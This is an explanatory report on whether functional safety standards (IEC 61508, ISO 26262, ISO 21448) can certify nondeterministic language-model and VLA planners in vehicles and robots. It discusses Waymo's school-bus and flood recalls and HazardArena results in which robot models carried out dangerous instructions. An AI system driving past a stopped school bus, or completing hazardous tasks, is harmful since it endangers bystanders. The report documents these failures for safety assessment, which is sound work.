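# Certifying nondeterministic language-model planners under functional safety standards

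## Language-model planners and what functional safety standards are for

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with the harm electrical and electronic control systems can do when they malfunction. Typical examples are an airbag computer that sets off the airbag on a smooth road, or a factory press that closes while an operator's hand is inside. Engineers in this field work to published standards, and few carmakers will buy brake or steering controllers without evidence that the controllers meet them.

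Developers of automated cars and robots have recently begun to add language-model planners to their control systems. A language-model planner is a component built on a large language model (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) that chooses a machine's next manoeuvre, task step or trajectory. Developers are attracted to these planners because a model trained on vast amounts of text and images can often make sense of a scene that no engineer anticipated. However, it can also misread a scene while every sensor and chip works as designed. The people who wrote the safety standards had other failures in mind, at first faults in electronics and later the limits of sensors and conventional algorithms. Carmakers, assessors and authorities now have to decide whether the concepts in those standards still work for language-model planners.

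### What a planner does

Engineers usually describe an automated machine in three stages: sense, plan and act. Sensing software turns camera images, radar echoes and lidar (laser) returns into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The planner uses that list, a destination and often a map to decide what the machine will do next. A controller then converts the decision into steering angles, brake pressures or motor torques, many times a second. As Li, Yin and colleagues note in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robot models, roboticists have traditionally built a separate module for each stage.

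Planning in a car has three layers. One program picks the roads, another picks the manoeuvre (yield, overtake, stop), and a third works out a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. A common type of conventional planner generates many candidate trajectories, penalises each one for passing close to obstacles, braking hard or breaking a traffic rule, and picks the one with the lowest total penalty. Engineers can read the penalty terms and argue about them. But the planner can't account for an important fact about a scene if nobody wrote a term for it, such as what a police officer means by a raised palm.

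### Adviser, chooser or VLA

A language model can help with that gap in three roles, which differ in how much of the decision it takes over.

As an adviser, the model interprets the scene alongside another planner and passes on its interpretation, for example that the officer is waving traffic through or that the lorry ahead is unloading. The other planner still produces the trajectory, and its designers decide how much weight the advice gets. The model can be slow because the car does not wait for its output.

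A language model used as a chooser picks the next high-level step and leaves the execution to other software. Li and colleagues cite SayCan, a 2022 Google robot system, as an early example. SayCan's language model scored each of the robot's skills, such as "go to the table" or "pick up the sponge", by how well it served the user's instruction. A second learned model scored how likely the skill was to succeed from where the robot stood, and the robot carried out the skill with the highest product of the two scores. In a car, the steps would be manoeuvres like "yield" or "change lanes", which a conventional planner would turn into a trajectory.

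Vision-language-action models (VLAs) have the most far-reaching role. They take images and text and output actions or a trajectory, often with written reasoning. Li and colleagues divide these models into a visual encoder that turns images into lists of numbers, a language backbone that combines those numbers with the instruction, and an action decoder that produces the commands.

Alpamayo, a family of openly released driving models from the chipmaker NVIDIA, shows how these parts fit together. According to NVIDIA (2026), encoders first convert recent video from several cameras, the car's own recent motion and an optional text command into a form that the language backbone can process. The backbone then writes a short causal explanation of the manoeuvre. A smaller network, with 2.3 billion parameters in the largest version, samples a trajectory conditioned on the backbone's internal state.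 The trajectory has 64 waypoints, one for every tenth of a second up to 6.4 seconds ahead. Internally, the network works with accelerations and curvatures instead of free points in space, so the output is a path that a vehicle could physically follow, though not necessarily one that it should.

The newest Alpamayo model can also output manoeuvres for a conventional planner to execute. The same model could therefore be a chooser in one car and a VLA in another, so a safety assessment has to start from the system around the model.

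### Which vehicles and robots use one

What the makers' claims mean depends on the level of automation. The industry uses a scale from the engineering society SAE. A Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road throughout. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within its stated operating conditions.

In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the driverless taxi company Waymo describes a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, that gives its driving system semantic "hints" in unusual scenes, such as a police officer using hand signals at a collision. Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive on their own. A faster network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data handles the immediate driving, and a separate layer checks each proposed trajectory.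 Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the same division between a fast sensor network and a slower "Driving VLM".

Calling the language model an adviser may understate its role, though. Waymo's 2026 slides list "VLM embeddings" among the model's internal signals, next to a decoder and its driving actions. Embeddings are lists of numbers that carry far more information than a verbal remark. If the decoder draws on them directly, the language model has more influence on the driving than the word "hints" suggests. The planner that receives the advice is also unconventional. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's commercial cars are controlled by a foundation model (a large general-purpose network) trained end to end. This means that training adjusts the whole chain together and engineers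 do not write the cost terms by hand.

The clearest case of a VLA in cars on sale is from Li Auto in China. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that its MACH VLA model has gone into mass production and that one multimodal model now covers perception, prediction and planning. Deliveries of the two cars launched in that half-year, the new L9 and L8, began in May and June 2026. Li Auto's first-quarter results (2026) had listed MindVLA, apparently the same model under an earlier name, as standard on both versions of the L9. Two electric cars that went on sale in 2025, the i8 and i6, already came with what Li Auto calls its "VLA Driver large model". These statements to investors give little engineering detail, so placing the system in the VLA role rests on the description of a single model that runs from perception to planning. Li Auto describes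 the product as assisted driving, and a human driver remains responsible.

VLA 2.0, from another Chinese carmaker, XPENG, is at best a borderline language-model planner despite its name. XPENG (2026) presents its main advance as removing the step in which earlier VLAs translated what they perceived into language before acting. Gasgoo's trade-press report *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March* adds that the model still integrates linguistic data with vision and motion, but without a language model as the intermediate translator. In the launch announcement, chief executive He Xiaopeng calls VLA 2.0 the first version designed for full autonomous driving, but according to the notes at the end, it remains a supervised system.

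XPENG's robotaxi also carries VLA 2.0. In *何小鹏：预计11月月销将首次超6万辆*, a November article on the company's third-quarter results for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 黄 (2026) reported that the robotaxi had completed more than 2,000 internal test orders and had won approval in October for Level 4 demonstration service across Guangzhou.

In a press release at the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA described its Alpamayo models as teachers that do not run directly in the vehicle. This contradicts a widely repeated claim, which Electrek reported from the same show, that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would reach American customers in the first quarter with NVIDIA's whole driving system, including Alpamayo's reasoning. In a separate post on the CLA, NVIDIA described an end-to-end AI system with a classical safety system running in parallel, and named neither Alpamayo nor any language model.

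The launch date also slipped. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*, a page last updated in November 2026, gives the first half of 2027 for both the United States and Germany. Mercedes-Benz developed the version already on sale in China with a different partner, the Chinese company Momenta. La Rocco reported in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, a German press article from October, that the system had already launched in North America, but the carmaker's own later page is the more reliable source.

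In distillation, the teacher is a large model that developers train a smaller student model to imitate, and only the student goes into the car. Distillation is needed partly because the largest Alpamayo model does not fit on the car computer NVIDIA intends for the students. The model took up about 72,000 mebibytes of memory in NVIDIA's own measurement, and the computer has 64 gigabytes. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around the end of 2026 or early 2027. An assessor of those cars will have to examine the student, because it may not have learned the teacher's good behaviour.

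The evidence on robots is more about models than about machines at work. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) distinguishes planning models, which break a task into steps for other controllers, from control models, which output motor commands, and integrated models, which do both. The planning models correspond to the chooser role. The paper, two of whose authors work at Siemens, rates 324 models capable of handling objects against 149 criteria for industrial use. A language model made most of the 48,276 individual judgements, and human experts checked the method. The paper found industrial maturity "limited and uneven", and even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. These ratings cover models described in the research literature, and a particular factory may have got further. XPENG's humanoid robot, IRON, has not yet started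 its first trials. 黄 reports that the first mass-produced units should start work in some of the company's own shops in early 2027.

None of these vehicle makers describes a car on the road with a language model in the chooser role. Their disclosures suggest that they are cautious, letting a language model plan only when a human driver can catch its errors. Li Auto's VLA plans under this arrangement, while Waymo, which carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, says it uses its language model only for advice. XPENG's robotaxi in Guangzhou would be an exception if VLA 2.0 counts as a language-model planner at all.

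### Where functional safety comes from

Functional safety developed in factories and chemical plants, where engineers from the 1970s on replaced relays and hard-wired safety circuits with programmable electronics. An engineer can list the few ways a relay can fail, but a computer running thousands of lines of code can fail in far more ways, most of them unrelated to wear.

This led to a distinction that all the later standards use. A random hardware failure happens when a part degrades, such as when a solder joint cracks or a memory cell loses its charge. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but the failure rate across a large population is fairly stable, so engineers can calculate it. They can also reduce the effect of a failure by adding a redundant part, since two independent parts seldom fail in the same hour.

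A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design, software or manufacturing process. It occurs whenever its triggering conditions arise, and every copy of the product has the same flaw. Redundancy with identical parts does not help, because two computers running the same faulty program will make the same error at the same time. There is also no wear-out rate to look up. The standards therefore address systematic failures by controlling how people work, through written requirements, independent reviews, restrictions on programming style and prescribed kinds of testing.

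Both treatments depend on a safety function's integrity level, a grade that rises with the risk the function has to control. In IEC 61508 the grades run from Safety Integrity Level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. For a function that operates continuously, SIL 1 allows a dangerous hardware failure at most once in 100,000 hours on average, and SIL 4 at most once in 100 million hours. Each higher level also requires a more rigorous development process. Cars have their own scale, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest.

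The usual hardware target for ASIL D is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. A million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, accumulate 300 million hours, so a fleet that size could meet the target and still have up to about three such failures a year. The target covers only random hardware failures, and no comparable number exists for the chance that the designers specified the wrong behaviour.

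A planner's misjudgement is a systematic failure. Every car with the same software version runs the same trained model, so whatever leads one car to misread a scene is present in all of them. But the development rules for systematic failures assume that somebody wrote down what the component should do and that a reviewer can compare the design with that text. This comparison is much harder for a trained model with billions of parameters.

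### Three standards

IEC 61508, the parent standard, applies to electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. The International Electrotechnical Commission published the first edition between 1998 and 2000 and the second in 2010. Sector committees have adapted it to their own machines. Makers of industrial robots mostly encounter it indirectly, through machinery standards such as IEC 62061, which derives from it, or ISO 13849, which has its own grading scheme.

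ISO 26262 is the adaptation for road vehicles. It appeared in 2011 for passenger cars, and a 2018 revision extended it to lorries, buses and motorcycles. It aims to ensure that malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems pose no unreasonable risk. A system that causes an accident while doing exactly what its designers specified therefore falls largely outside its scope.

ISO 21448 addresses that remainder. It covers risk from a system that has no fault but whose specification or performance is insufficient. Problems with driver assistance motivated the standard, such as an emergency brake that reacts to a metal bridge as if it were a stationary car. The International Organization for Standardization published a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. Engineers call it SOTIF, for safety of the intended functionality. It has no integrity levels of its own. Newer documents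 on AI in vehicles, chiefly ISO/PAS 8800, build on both car standards.

### What "certified" can mean

The two standards bodies write standards but do not certify anything. When a company describes a product as certified, it can mean one of several things, which provide very different levels of assurance.

A certificate may cover a company's development process. An outside assessor, often an accredited firm such as TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland or UL, audits how the company specifies, reviews and tests its products and confirms that these procedures conform to a standard. The audit shows that the company can work in the required way, but not that any particular product is safe.

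A certificate may also cover a component, such as a chip, a sensor or an operating system, which the assessor examines against the requirements for a stated integrity level and use. TÜV SÜD has certified DriveOS, the operating system beneath NVIDIA's in-car software, in this way at ASIL D. A distilled Alpamayo model will run on top of DriveOS. The certificate supports the claim that the operating system will run the model reliably, but it is not evidence that the model's decisions are good.

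Official approval of a vehicle also differs because it comes from a public authority and has legal force. In the European Union, and in other countries that apply United Nations vehicle regulations, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator investigates afterwards. Cities and regions may also license a company to operate a particular service there, as Guangzhou did with XPENG's robotaxi, but other authorities need not accept that licence.

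### The fire hose

We will test each of these concepts on one invented case. An automated delivery van with nobody on board turns into a residential street. A charged fire hose (one full of water under pressure) lies across the lane, supplying a crew inside a burning house. A firefighter stands on the kerb.

The van's sensors work correctly. The object list gives the hose's correct position and diameter, and it correctly labels a person standing still, out of the van's path, as a firefighter. The planner treats the hose as something the van may drive over slowly, like a speed bump or a cable cover. The controller follows the chosen trajectory to the centimetre. The hose bursts under a front wheel, the crew indoors loses its water, and the loose end whips across the pavement towards the firefighter.

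The van's planner lacked the ordinary knowledge that a fire hose in use must not be crushed. Many American traffic codes also express this as a rule against driving over an unprotected hose without the fire service's consent. A workshop would find no defect in the van, and its operating system could be correctly certified to ASIL D. A sharper camera would have delivered the same list, and a second computer with the same model would quite possibly have made the same choice.

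The error could occur in any of the three roles. An adviser might label the hose as passable, and the other planner would then drop its penalty for crossing it. A chooser might select "proceed slowly" instead of "stop". A VLA might draw the trajectory straight across the hose, perhaps with a fluent written explanation of why the way was clear.

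## Faults, functional insufficiencies and misjudged situations

The van that drove over the fire hose had no fault under ISO 26262, which defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail. The term covers a worn-out part and a line of code that contradicts its specification, since in each case the product departs from what its designers intended. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended behaviour is itself safe, according to the introduction to ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022).

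Under ISO 21448, the cause of the van's accident is a functional insufficiency. This can be a specification insufficiency, which is a gap or mistake in the description of what the system should do, or a performance insufficiency, which is a limit on what the technology can do. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) gives examples from motorway driving. A cruise control has a specification insufficiency if an incomplete rule for following distance lets it drive too close to the car in front. A lane-change assistant has a performance insufficiency if its radar range is too short.

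A planner's misjudgement is a systematic failure, and ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. It treats them separately because they need different remedies. A code reviewer can find a line that contradicts the specification, but not a rule missing from the specification.

### From triggering condition to harm

An insufficiency can have no effect for years, until a scenario contains a triggering condition, a specific condition that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Conrad and Schildbach describe a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The car brakes in time on a straight road, but on a bend the radar detects a slower car ahead too late and the cars collide.

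*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes the causal chain behind ISO 21448. A triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one element of the system, such as the planner. That element produces a wrong output, which contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. This behaviour may hurt nobody on an empty road, but it becomes a hazardous event in a scenario where it can lead to harm. Even then, the people involved may prevent the harm by braking, steering or jumping aside.

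For the van, the triggering condition is a charged hose across the lane. The insufficiency is that the planner does not connect the hose with the people who depend on it. The planner wrongly outputs a trajectory across the hose, and the hazardous behaviour is driving over it. The event is hazardous because a crew inside the house is using the water. Nobody in the van can brake, and the firefighter on the kerb has perhaps two seconds to wave the van down.

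The hardest part of applying the chain is identifying the wrong output. ISO 26262 defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one. An assessor can check perception software against a true value, because the hose has an actual width and position whatever the software reports. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that prediction and planning have no such ground truth. An assessor can only compare a planned action with a desired policy, so somebody must first work out what a good driver would do.

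In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) had the same problem when they sorted wrong outputs into 16 types. They could check a missed object or a wrong position against ground truth, and a right-of-way violation against traffic rules, but they used human intuition to judge whether a trajectory was unsafe or counter-intuitive. The van's trajectory is easy to call wrong only because many traffic codes contain a rule about hoses.

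### Four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about a scenario and whether the system behaves hazardously in it.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The system copes, and tests confirm it | Developers must change the system or restrict its use |
| **Unknown** | The system copes, though nobody has checked | Developers must search for these scenarios |

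Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. They test the known hazardous scenarios directly and search for unknown ones, for instance in long road trials and simulations. After the vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer continues the search by monitoring incidents.

The hose scenario was unknown and hazardous until the accident. Once the developer has studied the accident, the scenario is known, and a successful fix would make it no longer hazardous. But it is unclear how many similar scenarios the fix would cover. After a radar misses a car in heavy rain, engineers can vary the rain, the distance and the angle in small steps and map where detection fails. They have no similar scale for what a scene means. A planner that now stops for fire hoses may still drive over a cable that powers a field hospital, and engineers could not predict this by measuring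 how different the two scenes are.

### Was SOTIF built for perception?

Some engineers regard SOTIF as a standard for sensors and the software that interprets their data. If they are right, SOTIF doesn't apply to the van's planner, and neither of the two main car standards covers a misjudged situation.

The standard's scope gives this view some support. ISO applies the standard to functions for which "proper situational awareness is essential to safety" and which derive that awareness from complex sensors and processing algorithms. Much of the applied work also concerns sensing. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, argue that AI components without an ASIL can still cause SOTIF hazards. Their worked example is a perception module that wrongly reports a road as suitable for hands-off driving.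 Conrad and Schildbach found that an earlier SOTIF study of adaptive cruise control examined sensing but not planning, and that another, on lane keeping, gave planning no particular attention.

The rest of the published text contradicts the narrow reading. Clause 7.3.2 covers insufficiencies and triggering conditions of planning algorithms, and clause 10.4 covers verifying those algorithms. The introduction lists unexpected behaviour from a decision-making algorithm among the causes of hazards and describes such causes as particularly relevant to machine learning. A table of hazard causes explicitly assigns functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448. The phrase "situational awareness" is also broader than it looks, since human-factors researchers use it to include understanding what a perceived object means.

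The van's failure is therefore within the scope of ISO 21448, but the standard gives little guidance on it. Clause 7.3.2 fits on one page of a 181-page document. According to Conrad and Schildbach, it lists places to look, such as road infrastructure, the behaviour of other road users and "known planning algorithm limitations". The last entry helps only an analyst who already knows the limitations. ISO currently marks the standard as due for revision, so the guidance may grow.

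### A conventional planner under SOTIF analysis

Conrad and Schildbach applied this guidance to a planner for German motorways. They assumed that the planner always receives an accurate map and a complete, correctly classified list of objects, so any insufficiency they found had to lie in planning or in the planner's interaction with the surrounding modules. The same applies to the van.

Their planner uses model predictive control. Every 50 milliseconds it predicts the car's motion over the next six seconds, in 120 steps, and solves an optimisation problem. In words, it minimises this cost, with a tuning weight on each term:

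cost = −(progress along the road) + sum over all steps of (distance from lane centre + closeness to obstacles + steering and drivetrain effort)

The trajectory must also satisfy constraints that rule out collisions and any manoeuvre needing more grip than the tyres have. It must obey traffic rules, although the planner may relax these in an emergency. At the end of the six seconds, the car must be in a state it can safely remain in, such as standstill, or have a safe way out. The solver returns an exit flag, a code that indicates whether it found an optimal trajectory, found an acceptable one, proved that none exists, or failed to find any.

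Conrad and Schildbach defined two vehicle-level hazards: leaving the assigned lane and colliding with something. They then conducted a series of reviews to look for insufficiencies and the conditions that would trigger them. The last column of the table covers whether an engineer could repeat each review on a VLA.

| Review | Example of a finding | What the review relied on | Repeatable for a VLA? |
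|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions and scenarios | The car cannot help form a rescue alley | Human knowledge of motorways | Yes |
| System architecture | Planner and steering controller may set up oscillations | A known feedback structure | Partly |
| Connected modules | An object falling from a lorry may leave too little time to compute a new trajectory | A fixed time limit and a solver | Partly |
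| Algorithm and its outputs | A six-second plan may lead to a situation with no safe continuation | Constraints, tyre model and exit flags | No |
| Boundary values | Strong side wind on a steeply banked road may make a trajectory undrivable | Numerical parameters with known limits | For physical quantities only |
| Common conditions and environment | Wrong-way drivers and oil spills | Literature and brainstorming | Yes |

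The reviews produced 40 numbered triggering conditions and 14 insufficiencies. Conrad and Schildbach proposed a large simulation study to confirm the boundary cases but did not run it, so some of the findings remain unconfirmed.

The planner's explicit model was most useful in the repairs. For example, the car could drive so fast on an unrestricted motorway that it could not stop within the planner's six-second horizon. Conrad and Schildbach therefore capped the speed at the braking deceleration multiplied by six seconds. If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the cap is 48 metres per second, or about 173 km/h. On ice, at 1.5 metres per second squared, it drops to about 32 km/h. The exit flags also made it possible for a switch to hand control to a backup planner with a more accurate tyre model when the main planner proves that no acceptable trajectory exists.

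An engineer could calculate a similar speed cap for Alpamayo, whose trajectories cover 6.4 seconds. But a VLA generates a trajectory for every scene, including scenes it has misinterpreted, and has no exit flag to indicate that it found no safe trajectory. If a language model is used as an adviser or chooser, the conventional planner keeps its flags and constraints, but these apply only to the problem it was given. If an adviser has labelled the hose as passable, the solver will report a trajectory across it as optimal.

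The closest parallel to the fire hose is the rescue alley, the path that drivers in a German traffic jam must clear for ambulances and police. The planner has the position of every vehicle but still stays in its lane, because nothing in its cost function or constraints represents the rescue alley. Conrad and Schildbach found this gap by thinking about what happens on motorways, not from the equations. Their remedy was a special driving mode that the "encompassing system" must request when it detects such a jam. Somebody still has to build the component that recognises the situation, and a language model is an obvious candidate. Even a thorough analysis of a conventional planner can therefore leave the hardest problem to a language model.

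### Missing specification or performance limit?

Under ISO's definition, the van's insufficiency could lie in the specification of the vehicle's behaviour, the specification of an element such as the planner, or the performance of that element. Where it lies determines what the developer has to do next.

Suppose the specification lists the objects the van must not drive over but omits hoses. The developer can add a rule and a test for them. In a conventional planner, the rule becomes a new penalty term or constraint. Changing the specification does not change a language model, so the developer must also retrain the model, change its instructions or enforce the rule with separate software, and then check that the change worked. Adding hoses to the list does not fix its other omissions.

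Now suppose the specification requires the van to obey the traffic code, and the local code forbids driving over an unprotected hose. The specification covers the case but the planner fails to meet it, so this is a performance limit. Adding more text to the specification won't help. The developer has to find out how often the planner fails in such scenes, then improve it or keep the van away from them.

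A misjudged situation most plausibly reflects both an insufficient specification and insufficient performance. "Obey the traffic code" may be an adequate requirement for a vehicle, but it is too coarse for the team that trains the planner because it does not specify which scenes the training data and tests must contain. The planner then performs badly in the scenes they left out.

The performance limit deserves more weight, because developers choose language-model planners to handle scenes that nobody listed. A developer who relies on this ability has made ordinary knowledge part of the intended function, and cannot later excuse a failure by saying that hoses were not listed. This reading is hard to meet, because to state a failure rate the developer must define the set of scenes in which ordinary knowledge matters, and nobody has a complete list of those.

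### Misjudgements on the road

The fire hose case is invented, but even before language models entered cars, vehicles misjudged scenes they had detected. Fu and colleagues examined more than 2,500 disengagements (when a test vehicle leaves automated mode) from California's 2021 records. Insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults did. In one road-test video they studied, the software detected and tracked a pedestrian but failed to predict that the person would cross, and the human driver had to take over. Five of the team's 16 types of wrong output involve no sensor.

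A recent Waymo recall is similar to the fire hose case. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and drove on at reduced speed. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars operate. The detection was at least partly right, but the car should have stopped instead of only slowing down. The filing does not show how well the car had judged the depth, so perception may have contributed to the error.

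The school-bus cases are better documented. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an investigation the agency opened in October 2025, covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles. Topka, the director of the agency's defects office, later wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented.

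Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December. According to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and this aim could conflict with stopping for them. A car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus could determine that it was in the bus's way, and it then "reasoned that it should proceed". The car had recognised the bus and begun to yield, so this was a misjudged situation. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the behaviour and no collisions.

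The defect's history also complicates the four scenario areas, because a scenario that developers have tested and found safe is known to be safe only for the version they tested. The feature for clearing the way predated the dangerous behaviour, which appeared only with an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions.

Waymo completed the software remedy on 17 November 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry because most of the reported incidents had occurred after the remedy. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The regulator's finding casts doubt on the remedy but does not show that it had no effect, because the defective release had been in wide use for only about two months before the remedy, while the later reports may span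 most of a year. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, St-Pierre reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. ISO 21448 covers remote assistance that affects a vehicle's decisions, so the incident is a SOTIF matter even though a human made the mistake.

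None of these official documents mentions a language model. No public evidence connects Waymo's advisory vision-language model to the buses or the flood. Waymo used the word "reasoned" in the recall report to describe a decision, which does not indicate that the car produced written reasoning. The incidents show that automated vehicles misjudge situations, but not how often language-model planners do.

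### Open world or AI?

If vehicles with no known language-model planner make such mistakes, AI may not be the cause. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by university and industry engineers, attributes much of the difficulty to the open world. Developers cannot foresee every situation a vehicle will meet, whether they write its rules by hand or train a model.

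Nolte and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian hidden between parked cars. The vehicle drives too fast to stop because its specification omits hidden areas that might contain people. This gap exists before anyone has chosen an algorithm. If the developer then uses machine learning, closing the gap requires training data that includes labelled hidden areas. They therefore recommend analysing the vehicle's behaviour first, without reference to the technology, and then the risks specific to AI.

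Nolte and colleagues are responding to the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who had argued that machine learning "breaks the Vee". The Vee is the standard development process, in which engineers refine requirements step by step and later test the product against each level. With a trained model, engineers can no longer trace a requirement to the part that fulfils it. Nolte and colleagues reply that an open world also breaks the process, but they accept that AI adds problems of its own. Engineers cannot follow the inner workings of a very large model, and a slight change in its input can change its output substantially.

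That concession matters more for a language-model planner than the paper's main argument implies. An engineer can search a conventional planner's cost terms and confirm that none concerns hoses. A language model may well answer correctly when asked about driving over a fire hose, yet fail to use that knowledge when it produces a trajectory. This failure can occur even in a scene the developers anticipated, so it does not come from the open world.

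*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests robots for something close to this, using pairs of scenarios that require nearly the same movements but differ in meaning. In one pair, the robot places a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a cooktop in the dangerous one. A robot that completes only the safe version may be showing good judgement, but one that completes both has the skill and lacks the judgement.

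The benchmark has 51 scenarios in seven hazard categories, and the main experiment used ten pairs. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs on safe demonstrations only. They recorded whether each robot approached the task, whether it reached a point just short of irreversible harm (a "commit"), and whether it finished. Recording commits makes it possible to identify robots that avoid harm only because they are clumsy. In simulation, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones, but it reached the commit point in 61% of the dangerous runs.

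The pattern held in tests on a physical robot arm, which used harmless substitutes such as a soft mannequin for a baby. Across five groups of tasks, π0 completed 46.0% of the safe instructions and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. In the group on handing objects to a baby, the figures were 89% and 82%.

These robots could find and handle the right objects, so detection failure cannot explain the results. But they were told to carry out the dangerous task, whereas nobody told the van to cross the hose. HazardArena measures whether a model refuses a dangerous instruction, and the models had seen no examples of refusal during fine-tuning. The results don't show how often VLAs misread scenes on their own.

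Chen and colleagues also added refusal examples to the training data, equal in number to the safe demonstrations. On the physical robot, dangerous completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while performance on safe tasks hardly changed. This partly supports Nolte and colleagues, because developers can turn a hazard they have identified into a data requirement, and training on that data can work. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs where the safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded almost the same. Fire hoses can present the same problem. Crews sometimes lay a hose between rubber ramps so that traffic can cross it, and a planner that has learned to stop for hoses must still distinguish a protected hose from the unprotected one in front of the van.

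## Nondeterminism and what the standards require

Suppose the van's planner stops for the fire hose in 99 runs of the same scene and drives over it in the hundredth. Many engineers would refuse to certify it for that variation alone. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the premise behind such a refusal, that AI perception is inherently probabilistic while industrial standards require determinism. The paper's robot system uses a language model only at design time, to help turn the text of a standard into a distance formula. Fixed software applies the formula while the robot runs.

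Engineers use "nondeterministic" to mean at least four different things, and the usual remedies, greedy decoding and a fixed seed, address only some of them.

| Source of variation | Can the same recorded input give different outputs? | Does greedy decoding remove it? | Does a fixed seed remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Yes | For text, but not for a trajectory drawn from noise | Yes |
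| Order of arithmetic | Yes | No | No |
| Sensitivity to small input changes | No | No | No |
| Change of model version | Only between versions | No | No |

### Random sampling

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one using a random-number generator. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead. Sampling with a fixed seed starts the generator from the same state on every run, so the generator produces the same numbers each time.

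Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving model, uses random numbers at two points. It first samples an explanation token by token. Its trajectory network then refines random noise into a path over several steps (*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, 2026). Greedy decoding makes only the explanation repeatable, while a fixed seed makes the path repeatable too. When *VLADriveBench* (2026) gave Alpamayo its own explanation back with the seed fixed, the model produced the same trajectory.

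The noise can change success rates. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a simulated test in which GR00T-N1.5, a robot VLA, moved objects from a cabinet to a counter. The scenes stayed identical and only the noise varied. Ten repetitions of a 50-run test gave success rates from 12% to 28%. With 500 runs per test, they ranged from 19.6% to 22.6%. A fixed seed makes such results repeatable, but they then depend on which seed the testers picked.

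### Order of arithmetic

Rounding often makes a language model's output vary between runs, even with greedy decoding and a fixed seed. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most language models, split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the type of chip and on the batch size (the number of requests processed together). The resulting differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, and every later token depends on the one chosen.

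Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 experiment in which the company sent one prompt to a large open model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new software was slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate test on a job that took the ordinary software 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar system, which can also reproduce randomly sampled outputs when given the same seed.

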